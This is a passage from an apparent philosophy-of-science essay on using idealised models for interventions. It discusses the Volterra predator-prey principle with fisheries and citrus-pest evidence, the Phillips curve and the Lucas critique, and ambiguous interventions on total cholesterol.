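The endless cycles depend on these assumptions being exactly right. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, calls this the main mathematical problem with the model, because almost any small extra term makes the populations spiral towards the balance or away from it. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause put a microscopic predator and its prey together in test tubes. The predators usually ate all the prey and then starved, which the equations do not allow.

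The model's curves can match real data well. Mahaffy fits them to the numbers of hare and lynx pelts that the Hudson's Bay Company recorded from 1900 to 1920. The typical error is a little under 4,000 pelts, in a series where the number of hare pelts ranges from 7,600 to 77,400. Because the procedure adjusts six numbers to match about two cycles, the fit doesn't show whether the model could forecast a third.

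The Adriatic data do not show cycles. Mahaffy points out that using the balance to explain yearly catches assumes that the fish complete a cycle in less than a year. That is hard to believe of sharks, many of which take years to mature.

### Evidence from the sea

The Fiume figures are weak evidence for the principle. Volterra already knew them when he built the model, so their agreement with it did not test it. They also describe the fish at a market rather than the fish in the sea. GBIF's *Historical landings from the Rijeka (Croatia) fish market between 1914 and 1932* sorts the landings into 95 market categories. The predators' share rose from 12 to 21 per cent within a year, which seems too quick for slow-breeding animals. Perhaps the remaining boats fished in different places, or hungry customers bought fish they would once have refused. Räz notes that the statistician Egon Pearson was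 already disputing the findings in 1927.

Later surveys are somewhat better. *Impact of demersal fishery and evidence of the Volterra principle* (Legović 2008) compares research catches of bottom-living Adriatic fish from 1948–49 with catches from 1996–98, after fifty years of heavier fishing. Sharks and rays had declined. Bony fish had increased relative to them, and several species outright, although stocks as a whole were much smaller. *The role of fisheries and the environment in driving the decline* (Barausse et al. 2014) reports that catch rates at Chioggia, the main fishing port of the northern Adriatic, had fallen to 2.4 per cent of their 1940s average for skates and 10.6 per cent for catsharks.

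Most of this has a simpler explanation. Animals that breed slowly decline more under the same fishing, whether or not they eat the fish that survive, so the change in proportions alone is weak evidence about predation. The outright increases are better evidence, since extra fishing should not by itself make any species more common. Even these need careful interpretation, because the later nets caught fish down to about 2 centimetres and the earlier ones only down to 3.6.

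### Evidence from the orchards

The cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect, reached California from Australia in the 1860s and became a serious pest of citrus trees. In 1888 entomologists brought in two of its natural enemies, the vedalia beetle and a parasitic fly. The University of California's agricultural division, UC ANR (2011), credits their success with founding the science of classical biological control, in which people import a pest's enemies from its home country.

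Growers began using DDT in the 1940s. *Unusual scale development and use of DDT complicate summer control programs* (Woglum, 1946) reported that the scale was tending to increase, particularly in groves treated with DDT. *DDT for control of citrus thrips and citricola scale* (Ewart and DeBach, 1947) warned growers not to spray DDT where cottony cushion scale was present. *Cottony cushion scale, vedalia and DDT in central California* (DeBach, 1947) described the loss of the scale's natural enemies and renewed outbreaks.

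Woglum's comparison between groves is useful but may be biased, because growers choose which groves to spray and may choose those that already have more insects. A later episode largely avoids this problem. In California's desert citrus areas, the beetle normally had the scale under control before June. Bartlett and Lagace (1960), in *Interference with the biological control of cottony-cushion scale by insecticides*, found that malathion, parathion and DDT drifting in from neighbouring land killed so many beetles that growers had to use chemicals against the scale. Those sprays were not aimed at the citrus, so they were not a response to the number of scale insects on the trees, which brings the case closer to an intervention in Woodward's sense.

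According to UC IPM, the university's pest management programme, infestations in the San Joaquin Valley still follow the use of insecticides that temporarily destroy the scale's enemies, although the products are now pyrethroids, neonicotinoids and insect growth regulators.

This is good evidence that a broad insecticide can increase a pest's numbers by killing its predators. It is weaker evidence for the more surprising part of Volterra's result, that the pest increases even when the poison kills both species at the same rate. If DDT killed beetles easily and scale insects hardly at all, a grower could have predicted the outbreaks without Volterra's model.

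### Varying the false assumptions

Population biologists often cannot check a model against a better one, so they check it against other models that are false in different ways. Richard Levins described this practice in 1966. He called a result a robust theorem when several models all led to it, despite sharing only a biological assumption and simplifying everything else differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Harris says in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that this line has become a shibboleth for advocates of the method.

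This table compares four versions of the poisoned crop example. All four start with 500 pests, and the poison again adds 0.2 to both death rates. In the second row, the pests run short of food as they approach 1,600. In the last two rows, the predators can also get full, which caps the yearly birth rate per predator at 2 in one row and 1.2 in the other.

| Version of the model | Pests after poison | Predators before | Predators after |
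|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 700 | 100 | 80 |
| Limited food for pests | 700 | 69 | 36 |
| Limited food, births capped at 2 | 808 | 69 | 34 |
| Limited food, births capped at 1.2 | 980 | 69 | 26 |

The pests increase and the predators decrease in every case. But the increase in pests ranges from 40 to 96 per cent, and a farmer who counted 500 pests before spraying could not tell from that count which row to use.

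In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Weisberg worked through changes of these two kinds and looked for the structure the models had in common. In *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008), he and Kenneth Reisman distinguished three types of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it survives different values of r, a, b and m; structural robustness if it survives the addition of new causes, such as crowding among the prey; and representational robustness if it survives a change in the kind of mathematics.

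For the last of these, they used two individual-based models, one of which simulates wolves and sheep. Such models track each animal separately in a space divided into cells, with chance affecting what happens to it at every step, rather than using an equation for the whole population. This removes Volterra's fractional animals and perfectly smooth births and deaths. A general poison still increased the prey and reduced the predators, although a simulation shows this only for the cases simulated.

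Räz replaced the search through separate models with a proof. He writes the equations as

dV/dt = rVf(V) − p(V)P
dP/dt = p(V)P − mP

Here f(V) describes how crowding affects the growth of the prey, and p(V) is the amount each predator eats, in units that make b equal to 1. At the balance p(V*) = m, and it follows that

P*/V* = rf(V*)/m

A poison lowers r and raises m. With a higher m, the predators need to eat more to replace themselves, so if p rises with the number of prey, the new balance has more prey. If f never rises with the number of prey, f(V*) cannot be higher than before. The ratio of predators to prey therefore has to fall, whatever the exact shapes of the two curves.

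### Whether agreement among false models is evidence

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a result can be false even when several different models agree on it. If biologists knew that one model in a set was true, anything all the models implied would also be true. But they rarely know this, so the agreement might only reflect an error the models share. Levins replied that he had never meant robustness to replace observation, only to help find how far a result extends.

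Weisberg goes a little further and holds that a robust theorem has "low-level confirmation", meaning that there is reason to trust this sort of mathematics to represent populations adequately. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, in *Buyer beware* (2011), think that even this exaggerates the method's power, and call it a method of discovery instead of confirmation. In *Robustness Redux* (2013), Odenbaugh presents one difficulty as a dilemma. When a modeller replaces a suspicious assumption, the new one is either true, in which case the modeller could simply have used it, or another idealisation, in which case the worry remains.

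Jonah Schupbach, whose argument Räz summarises, offers a partial answer. When the principle still holds in a model that limits the prey's food, biologists can rule out one rival explanation of the original result, that it arose only because Volterra gave the prey unlimited food. This seems right, and it doesn't require the new model to be true, but it rules out only one rival explanation at a time. Räz adds that if two models each remove a different false assumption, and nobody can find a general model that removes both, the result may still depend on at least one of them.

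Räz's proof avoids Odenbaugh's dilemma better than the separate models do, because it assumes only that one curve never rises and the other always does, instead of replacing one false curve with another. Real insects may well meet that condition even if nobody can write down their curves. But the proof also shows that the critics were partly right, because Weisberg's differential equations were special cases of one general model and so were never independent.

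Evidence that beetles control scale insects in a particular grove has to come from examining its trees, as the Californian entomologists did, and not from the proof or the table.

### Where the principle fails

Volterra himself stated one limit, that the prey must still be able to grow. In the worked example, adding 0.5 to both death rates gives 1,000 pests and 50 predators, and adding 0.9 gives 1,400 pests and 10 predators. Adding more than 1 makes both species die out.

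Räz's proof identifies other exceptions. Prey may breed better as their numbers rise, at least while they are scarce. Suppose that, before poisoning, the pests' growth rate would be 1 at a population of 500 and 2 at 700. The balance after poisoning is then 700 pests and 180 predators, so the ratio of predators to pests has risen. Weisberg and Reisman had stated the principle for any pair of species in which prey increase the number of predators and predators reduce the number of prey. Räz points out that this is too broad because it places no condition on how the prey population grows without predators.

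The balance in this example is unstable, however, so real populations would not stay near it. Räz thinks that exceptions can also occur at a stable balance, but his condition for stability rules them out for small doses. It requires p to rise by a larger proportion than f as the prey increase, and a small dose then still lowers the ratio. An exception would need a dose large enough to move the populations across an unstable range to a different stable balance.

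Predators may also eat less when prey are abundant, for instance because the prey are toxic or get in one another's way. The second half of the proof then fails, and again the balance point is not stable. Predators with limited appetites can cause a different problem, permanent cycles. The principle still holds for the balance point, but farmers care about the average, and Volterra's proof that the two are equal no longer applies.

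Adding more species causes further problems. Volterra extended his result to many species, but only by excluding any that are both predator and prey, which rules out most animals in a real sea. Peter Yodzis increased the death rate of one species at a time in models of whole food webs, and Holmes and Kareiva (2000) describe his work as an example of how counterintuitive a community's response can be.

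### Directions and amounts

When a grower asks whether to spray, the model gives an adviser good reason to check whether a predator is limiting the pest's numbers and whether the spray would kill that predator. If both are true, the adviser can warn that the pest is likely to end up more common. In Woodward's terms, the direction of the change is invariant across many doses and many versions of the model, but the size of the change is not. The model is also little help with timing, since the pests decline at first.

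For some decisions, it is enough to know the direction of a change. A grower choosing between a broad insecticide and one that spares beetles does not need to know whether the broad one would increase the pest population by 40 per cent or by 96 per cent.

A fisheries official who has to set a quota does need an amount, and the equations are dangerous for this purpose. Suppose the 500 prey are fish, and boats remove both species at the same rate. At a rate of 0.2, the yearly catch of prey averages 140. At 0.5 it is 500, and at 0.9 it is 1,260. Volterra calculated that the catch keeps growing as fishing approaches the rate that destroys both stocks, with an upper limit of 1,500 in this example, so an official who used the model to find the largest sustainable catch would bring the fishery close to collapse.

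## The Phillips curve in economic policy

People can respond to a model as well as to the intervention based on it, whereas scale insects respond only to the spray. If a government uses an economic model to choose its policy, workers and firms may notice the policy and change the behaviour that the model describes. The best-known case is the Phillips curve, a relation between unemployment and the growth of wages or prices. It fitted British data from 1861 to 1957 well, but by the late 1970s many economists had concluded that no government could use it to keep unemployment low permanently.

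### Wages and unemployment in Britain

Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, treated wages as the price of labour. Wages rise quickly when unemployment is low because employers bid against one another for workers, but they fall only slowly when it is high because workers resist cuts.

To measure this, Phillips sorted the years from 1861 to 1913 into six groups by their unemployment rate and averaged each group. Every group mixed years of rising and falling unemployment, so the averages roughly cancelled the effect of the direction of change. The curve through them was

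y + 0.900 = 9.638 x^(−1.394)

where x is the percentage unemployed and y the yearly percentage change in wage rates. Unemployment of 2 per cent goes with wage growth of 2.8 per cent, and wages stop rising at 5.5 per cent. Because the curve is steep at low unemployment, swings raise average wage growth. An economy that alternates between 1 and 3 per cent unemployment has average wage growth of 5 per cent, although its average unemployment is still 2 per cent.

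Phillips then compared the curve with later years. From 1925 to 1929 unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent and wages fell by 0.60 per cent a year, close to the 0.56 per cent fall given by the curve. From 1953 to 1957 wage growth ranged from 3.0 to 7.9 per cent, and the curve was never wrong by more than 0.2 of a percentage point. The second result is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Phillips related wages to unemployment seven months earlier and chose that lag after seeing where the points lay without it.

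In 1951 wages rose by 10.5 per cent, about twice the 5.2 per cent that the curve predicted. Phillips attributed the difference to import prices, which had risen by about a quarter in each of two successive years. He thought the cost of living could be ignored in ordinary years. In his example, productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, competition for labour raises wages by 3 per cent, and imports make up a fifth of national income. Import prices would then have to rise by more than 13 per cent a year before cost-of-living claims added anything to wages. Below that rate, cost-of-living increases would only replace raises that employers would have given anyway.

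Phillips concluded that stable prices would go with unemployment of a little under 2.5 per cent, and called his conclusions tentative. His calculation did not include the inflation that workers and employers expect.

### The menu and the warnings

Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States in 1960, with price inflation in place of wage growth. They guessed that stable prices would require unemployment of 5 to 6 per cent, and that reducing unemployment to 3 per cent would mean inflation of 4 to 5 per cent. In the caption, they called the curve a "menu of choice".

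According to Humphrey (1986), economists widely interpreted the curve as a stable menu of policy choices. How far Samuelson and Solow encouraged this is disputed. Schwarzer, in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the "Menu of Choice"*, finds that they offered a trade-off but were very sceptical that it would last, partly because they suspected that it depended on "remembered experience". *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve* argues that readers in the 1960s did not take their article as a case for inflation. Still, the large statistical models that forecasters used to study the economy had the menu built in. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, reports that economists had used most of the major models to test whether permanently higher inflation would change average unemployment, and that all of those tested implied it would.

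Two economists had already explained why this was doubtful. Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, argued that if a government holds unemployment below an equilibrium rate, people come to expect the resulting inflation and add it to their wage and price decisions. The whole curve then shifts up by the increase in expected inflation. In the long run, any steady rate of inflation is compatible only with the equilibrium rate of unemployment. A government can still lower unemployment temporarily, but this leaves inflation permanently higher, so the choice depends on how much the government values the present over the future.

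Milton Friedman made much the same argument to the American Economic Association in December 1967. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, quote his summary that "there is always a temporary trade-off between inflation and unemployment" but no permanent one. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, considers this the most durable part of the address.

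The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages show what followed.

| Year | Inflation in consumer prices | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 1965 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 1969 | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 1970 | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 1973 | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| 1975 | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| 1979 | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| 1980 | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| 1983 | 3.2% | 9.6% |

The first three rows could come from a single menu of inflation and unemployment rates, but the later rows don't fit that menu. The years before the first oil crisis are better evidence for Phelps and Friedman than 1975 and 1980, because oil prices had just soared in both of those later cases, which would have raised inflation and unemployment whatever anyone expected. Unemployment was nearly the same in 1970 as in 1965, but inflation was four percentage points higher.

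Phillips's own data are slightly at odds with the two critics' argument. British retail prices rose by roughly 2 to 5 per cent a year between 1953 and 1957, yet wage changes still fit a curve from a period when prices had no lasting upward trend. Perhaps people did not yet expect inflation to continue. If so, expectations can take many years to change, and a government may meanwhile mistake a temporary gain for a permanent one.

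### A regression that is right for one year

Lucas turned the warning into a general argument about statistical models. A small invented economy is enough to illustrate it. Suppose that unemployment u is normally 6 per cent, and falls below that only when inflation π is higher than the inflation πᵉ that people expect:

u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

For many years the central bank aims at 2 per cent inflation, and everyone expects 2 per cent. Accidents push actual inflation to 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 per cent, and unemployment is then 7, 6.5, 6, 5.5 or 5 per cent. An economist who has never heard of expectations fits a line to these figures and gets

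u = 7 − 0.5π

The line fits the data perfectly and implies that 6 per cent inflation would hold unemployment at 4 per cent indefinitely, so the government adopts that policy. Suppose that each year people move their expectation of inflation halfway towards the actual rate.

| Year of 6% inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
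| 2 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 4% | 5.75% |
| 5 | 5.75% | 4% | 5.88% |

In the first year the line is exactly right. After that, the reduction in unemployment halves every year, and in the end the country has its old unemployment rate and 6 per cent inflation. To keep unemployment at 4 per cent, the government would have to push inflation four points above what people expect every year, to 6, 8, 10, 12 per cent and so on. Returning inflation to 2 per cent raises unemployment to 8 per cent, after which it declines. The total extra unemployment in this period exactly equals the total reduction after inflation was raised.

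More data from the quiet years would not have helped, because expected inflation never varied in those years. Each point of unexpected inflation in this economy reduces unemployment by half a point, whereas pushing a barometer's needle never brings rain. The economist has found a real causal effect but attributed it to inflation rather than to unexpected inflation. This mistake has no consequences until a policy causes a change in inflation that everyone expects.

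An announced policy of higher inflation is not an intervention on inflation by Woodward's definition, because the announcement changes expectations directly. A secret policy might qualify, but it would not stay secret, because people can see prices.

All this assumes that expected inflation has a weight of one in the equation. Phelps also considered smaller weights. With a weight of 0.7, moving from 2 to 6 per cent inflation would lower unemployment permanently, but by 0.6 of a point instead of the 2 points on the fitted line. The first statistical tests, by Solow, James Tobin and Robert Gordon, did find weights below one. As Hall and Sargent explain, these tests assumed that people expect a rise in inflation to persist in full. If in the past only 60 per cent of a rise usually lasted into the next year, sensible people would expect 60 per cent of it to last, and such a test would give a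 weight of 0.6 even if everybody took full account of expected inflation.

### Lucas's sellers and the investment tax credit

In Lucas's own model, the surprise works by confusing sellers. Each sees the price in one market and can't tell whether it has risen because customers want more of that particular good or because all prices are rising. The sensible response is to assume some of each, and produce a little more. Output y then depends on the gap between the general price level p and the level people expected, p̄:

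y = normal output + θβ(p − p̄), where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here β is how strongly sellers respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their market, τ² is the variance of these market-specific changes, and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, θ is 0.8. If the government causes surprise inflation more often and σ² rises to 12, θ drops to 0.25, because sellers have learnt that a high price usually means inflation. Each surprise then has less than a third of its former effect. So even an economist who had included expected inflation from the start would have relied on a coefficient that the policy changes.

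Lucas applied the same reasoning to a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Other economists had estimated its effect on the assumption that firms would regard it as permanent. Suppose instead that the credit lasts for one year at a time and that, when it is off, there is a chance q of one in five each year that it will return. Firms then hurry to invest before it lapses. With a cost of capital r of 14 per cent and depreciation δ of 15 per cent, the credit raises the stock of equipment that firms want by

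(1 + r + q(1 − δ))/(r + δ) = 1.31/0.29 ≈ 4.5

times as much as a permanent credit would. (The calculation assumes that firms can adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic lag to reduce the figure.) "Introduce a tax credit" is therefore an ambiguous instruction until someone says how long firms will believe it is going to last.

Lucas accepted that the large statistical models forecast well. He noted that forecasters ignored data from before 1947, kept refitting their equations and shifted the constants whenever recent forecasts had been too high or too low. These habits make sense if the coefficients drift, and they produce good forecasts of the next few months, but they do not help predict what a different policy would do over ten years. Lucas thought economists could make such long-run comparisons only between stable policy rules that the public understands. When policy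 is a series of unannounced, improvised decisions, nobody can predict how people will act because nobody knows what they will expect.

### Friedman's other argument

Friedman's 1967 warning is hard to reconcile with his 1953 essay on method. Critics had complained that economic theory assumes businesses maximise their profits when in fact they do not. Friedman replied that a theory should be judged by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. By that standard the Phillips curve had done very well. It was fitted to data ending in 1913, and forty years later it still matched British wage growth to within a fraction of a percentage point.

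Mäki shows in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman's essay takes several incompatible positions. Friedman sometimes treats the unrealism of assumptions as irrelevant and sometimes as a virtue. Neither view can be right in general, because a theory of the used-car market that assumed buyers and sellers were equally well informed would miss what is distinctive about that market. But Friedman also wrote that assumptions need to be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose at hand", and that predictive tests are how we find out whether they are. A theory of business needs to include costs but not the colour of a businessman's eyes, because only the costs affect what the business does.

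That more moderate position survives the Phillips curve, but only if a model is judged by the predictions relevant to its intended use. For a government choosing an inflation rate, these are predictions about what happens after it changes its policy. Data from Britain before 1914 provided no tests of such predictions. When the relevant test is the policy itself, a government can find problems beforehand only by examining the model's assumptions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this point against Friedman in 1992 by comparing a theory to a used car. A road test is informative, but a buyer who plans to drive somewhere new should also look under the bonnet.

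Alan Musgrave proposed in 1981 that the same unrealistic assumption can be used to make quite different claims. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, develops the idea with a model of a country that has no foreign trade. Nobody who uses the model believes that the country has none. They may mean that its trade is too small to matter for their purpose (negligibility), that the model applies only to countries with little or no trade (applicability), that leaving trade out makes the mathematics manageable (tractability), or that a later version will include it (an early step). Unlike the bare assumption, each of these claims could be true.

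The corresponding assumption behind the menu is that expected inflation never changes. As a claim that such changes have negligible effects, it was roughly true of Phillips's first period. British prices in 1913 were not far from their 1861 level, so changes in expected inflation probably had little effect on wages. The claim became false once a government set out to raise inflation permanently. As a limit on where the menu applies, the assumption remained true, but it excluded a policy of lasting inflation. It also succeeded as a first step, because Phelps and Friedman then added expected inflation.

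The claim that expected inflation was negligible failed because of the policy. Phillips had checked a similar claim about the cost of living and worked out how fast import prices would have to rise for it to fail. His data did not allow the same check for expected inflation, which is perhaps why it was easy to miss. Adding a neglected term mostly changed the size of the answer for the falling body and the van der Waals gas, but adding expected inflation eliminated the long-run trade-off that had made the curve attractive.

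### Regularities that need a shield

Cartwright offers an explanation of why the curve lasted so long and then broke down. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argued that regularities are rare in nature and society, and that those we do find are usually produced by what she called a nomological machine. This is an arrangement of parts with stable capacities, shielded from outside disturbance, which behaves the same way each time it runs. A planet's orbit is regular only when no other large body is nearby. Economic regularities likewise depend on the right institutions.

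The gold standard was plausibly part of what shielded the Phillips curve from disturbance before 1914. The pound's fixed value in gold kept prices from rising continuously for decades, so people had little reason to expect that they would. A government that treats the curve as a menu of inflation and unemployment rates and chooses steady inflation has to give up any such restraint, and so removes a condition that the curve may have depended on.

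Cartwright and Lucas would both have warned against treating the Phillips curve as a menu of inflation and unemployment rates, but they differ about what to do instead. Lucas wanted to build on people's preferences and the available technology, which he expected to stay the same when policy changes. Cartwright sees no general reason why a deeper relation should be more stable, since it too will hold only within some arrangement. Her advice is harder to follow, because policymakers seldom know which conditions protect a relation from disruption until those conditions have gone.

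People's reactions to a model can also make it more accurate. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. The formula described prices on the Chicago exchange rather poorly when trading began there in 1973. Within a few years prices were close to the formula, partly because traders had started to use it. After the crash of 1987, prices moved away from it again. Similarly, if firms and unions believe that a 2 per cent inflation target will be met, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps to keep inflation there.

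### Whether models of individual choice are any safer

Many economists took Lucas's argument as a reason to derive their models from the decisions of individual households and firms. But those models also contain false assumptions. One is rational expectations, the assumption that people forecast as well as the model allows. Hall and Sargent call this a "communism of models", in which the economist and everybody in the economy share the same model. The people in Lucas's early model know the relevant probabilities, but the model does not include how they learnt them. That omission is most serious just after a policy change, when people are still finding out what the new policy is.

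The supposedly deep parameters also do not always stay constant. Many of these models fix the probability that a firm will change its prices in a given quarter, but firms change prices more often when inflation is high, because keeping an old price then costs them more. In 2007, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let such parameters vary over time in a model of the US economy and found that the price-setting parameters moved with inflation. A parameter like this is no more invariant than the slope of the old Phillips curve, even though it describes what a firm does. Lucas himself offered only a guess about sellers when he wrote that he would expect β to be "reasonably stable".

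Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* takes up a further difficulty, raised by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon. Lucas's method compares one permanent rule with another. But if a government is free to choose between rules, people with rational expectations should already have allowed for the chance that it would switch. A model in which they expect the old rule to last for ever, until the day it ends, assumes the sort of poor foresight that Lucas had criticised. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choices as well. That may improve forecasts, but a model that already predicts what the government will do leaves less room for advising it.

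Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the statistical evidence in 1995 and found almost none that policy changes had shifted equations in the way Lucas described. Their finding does not refute Lucas's argument, which is about what can happen, and small policy changes may go largely unnoticed. But it means that a model's omission of expectations is a reason to investigate the model and not, by itself, a reason to reject it.

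### Measuring the slope, and doing without the full model

In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (2022), Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson controlled for long-run inflation expectations without observing them. They compared US states from 1978 onwards, using prices of things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals. The states share a central bank, so beliefs about long-run inflation should be much the same everywhere and drop out of the comparison. Inflation was only about a third of a percentage point lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment, and the relation was nearly as weak in the early 1980s as later.

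This changes the usual account of how the United States ended its great inflation. Between 1979 and 1982 unemployment rose by about four points, which at that slope would lower inflation by one to two points. Inflation fell by ten points between 1980 and 1983. Hazell and colleagues attribute most of the fall in underlying inflation to a change in long-run expectations. But the comparison between states cannot show what changed those expectations, because it cancels them out. It measures what happens to inflation when unemployment rises in a state such as Ohio and the central bank keeps its policy unchanged.

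In 2023, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf asked how much economists can learn about a new policy rule without a complete model of the economy. They assumed, as many modern models do, that households and firms respond to current and future interest rates but not to the rule that produces them. Under this assumption, a new rule has the same effects as a suitable combination of surprise announcements about interest rates, and economists can estimate the effects of such announcements from past surprises.

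Suppose that after some shock a new rule would have kept interest rates one point higher than they were for two years. One kind of past surprise raised rates by a point in the first year and half a point in the second, and lowered inflation by 0.3 points. Another raised rates by a point in the second year only, and lowered inflation by 0.2. One dose of the first and half a dose of the second give the right path of interest rates, and lower inflation by 0.4 points. (In practice, a rule responds to inflation as well as affecting it, so the doses have to satisfy both conditions together.)

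This answers much of Lucas's objection, because the responses already include whatever people came to expect after the announcements. But economists have measured only a few kinds of surprise, so they can usually match a new rule only roughly, and adding up doses works only if effects are proportional to their causes. The assumption about interest rates also excludes Lucas's confused sellers, for whom the rule itself matters because it determines how much they can infer from a price.

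### Inflation after 2021

In the United States, consumer prices rose by 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022 and by 3.0 per cent in the year to June 2023. Unemployment was 3.6 per cent in both months. A simple Phillips curve, which relates inflation only to unemployment, cannot account for this six-point fall in inflation.

Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2025), estimated separate equations for prices, wages and expectations. They found that most of the rise in inflation came from energy and food prices and from shortages of particular goods such as cars, and that the tight labour market contributed little at first. Its effects lasted longer, though, and mattered more as the shortages eased. Long-run inflation expectations hardly moved, which would help to explain why inflation could fall so far without a rise in unemployment.

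Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2023 that the curve is flat in normal times but steep when job vacancies outnumber unemployed people. American employers had about two vacancies for every unemployed person in early 2022 and about one and a half in mid-2023, so the labour market cooled even though unemployment stayed the same. Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier disagreed in work published in 2025, which explained inflation mainly by supply problems and short-run expectations and saw little need for a steep section of the curve.

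If the Phillips curve is steep when the labour market is tight, a central bank can bring inflation down quickly by cooling demand, with few job losses. If short-run expectations drove most of the inflation since 2021, the bank has more reason to act before people get used to rising prices. Both accounts fit the data from those years reasonably well, much as two sets of equations fitted the unclipped tomato plants.

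### Adequate for what

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2020 that modellers should ask whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, rather than whether it is a good representation in general. Adequacy depends on the fit between model and target, but also on who is using the model, by what method and in what circumstances. The Phillips curve u = 7 − 0.5π, for example, was adequate for forecasting next year's unemployment in an economy where everyone expected 2 per cent inflation, but inadequate for choosing the next decade's inflation rate.

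Blanchard had proposed a similar division of labour for macroeconomics in 2018, with five kinds of model. Foundational models make a theoretical point, as Lucas's model of sellers does. Economists use the standard models built from individual choice to explore how particular distortions, such as slow price changes, affect the whole economy. Policy models have to fit the data and allow comparisons between actual policies, and Blanchard thought they should be free to depart from strict theory to do so. Toy models, like the three-term equation for unemployment above, give a quick first idea of a problem. Forecasting models need only forecast well. He considered it a mistake to expect one model to serve all five purposes.

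The categories are hard to keep apart in a central bank. The bank raises interest rates when it forecasts high inflation, so even a model built only for forecasting affects policy. If the public knows how the bank responds to its forecasts, the model also affects public expectations. The stated purpose would then have to cover the bank's response and the public's knowledge of it, and accurate forecasts under the old policy would not be enough to show that the model was adequate.

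## Total cholesterol and interventions that are not well defined

The effect of Lucas's tax credit depended on how long firms expected it to last. An instruction to lower a patient's total cholesterol is ambiguous for the simpler reason that the total is a sum, and equal changes in different parts of it may have different effects.

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that travels in the blood inside particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries it into artery walls, where it builds up and can lead to a heart attack. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries some of it away, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and a smaller amount in other particles, which the examples below ignore.

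### One total and two risks

Suppose that the average person has 130 milligrams of LDL cholesterol and 50 of HDL cholesterol per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and that the risk of heart disease over ten years, in per cent, is

risk = 10 + 0.1(LDL − 130) − 0.1(HDL − 50)

Suppose also that LDL varies more from person to person than HDL does (standard deviations of 35 and 15), and that the two are unrelated. A high total then usually means high LDL, so the total predicts disease. People with a total of 160 have an average risk of 8.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for people with a total of 180. A doctor offers an average patient two treatments.

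| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 130 | 50 | 180 | 10% |
| Treatment that lowers LDL | 110 | 50 | 160 | 8% |
| Treatment that lowers HDL | 130 | 30 | 160 | 12% |

Both treatments lower total cholesterol to 160, but one reduces the risk and the other increases it. Neither results in the 8.6 per cent risk found in people whose total is 160 without treatment.

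*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) introduced this problem with an imaginary history of heart research. Researchers who don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, recommend diets that lower the total. The diets change the two kinds in different proportions, so experiments with them give different results. Randomisation would not reveal the cause, because a trial of a single diet gives one clear answer, and its data don't show that another diet with the same effect on the total would have given a different one.

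Ambiguity can also cause errors when causes are inferred from observational data. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL also causes a second disease. A standard method that assumes every intervention is unambiguous treats HDL as a hidden common cause of total cholesterol and that disease, so it wrongly implies that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the disease. In fact, any treatment that changes the total by changing HDL does affect the disease. A version of the method that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell" for this effect.

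Setting a sum can have a well-defined effect. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers in their example so that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, however it divides into LDL and HDL. Setting the total then has a single effect on heart disease, although its effect on the second disease remains ambiguous. As a rough check in observational data, the proportions of LDL and HDL should not predict who develops heart disease among people with the same total.

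### A drug that raised HDL

The obvious fix is to replace total cholesterol with its parts. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, recommends this when their effects differ too much to ignore. Keeping the total in the model as well would not help, because changing the total while holding HDL fixed is the same as changing LDL.

Splitting total cholesterol into HDL and LDL is enough only if "raise HDL" has a single effect. Drug companies spent billions in the hope that it would, targeting CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. As *Unravelling HDL* recounts, people born with less active CETP tend to have more HDL cholesterol, less LDL cholesterol and less heart disease, so a drug that blocked CETP seemed likely to have the same benefits.

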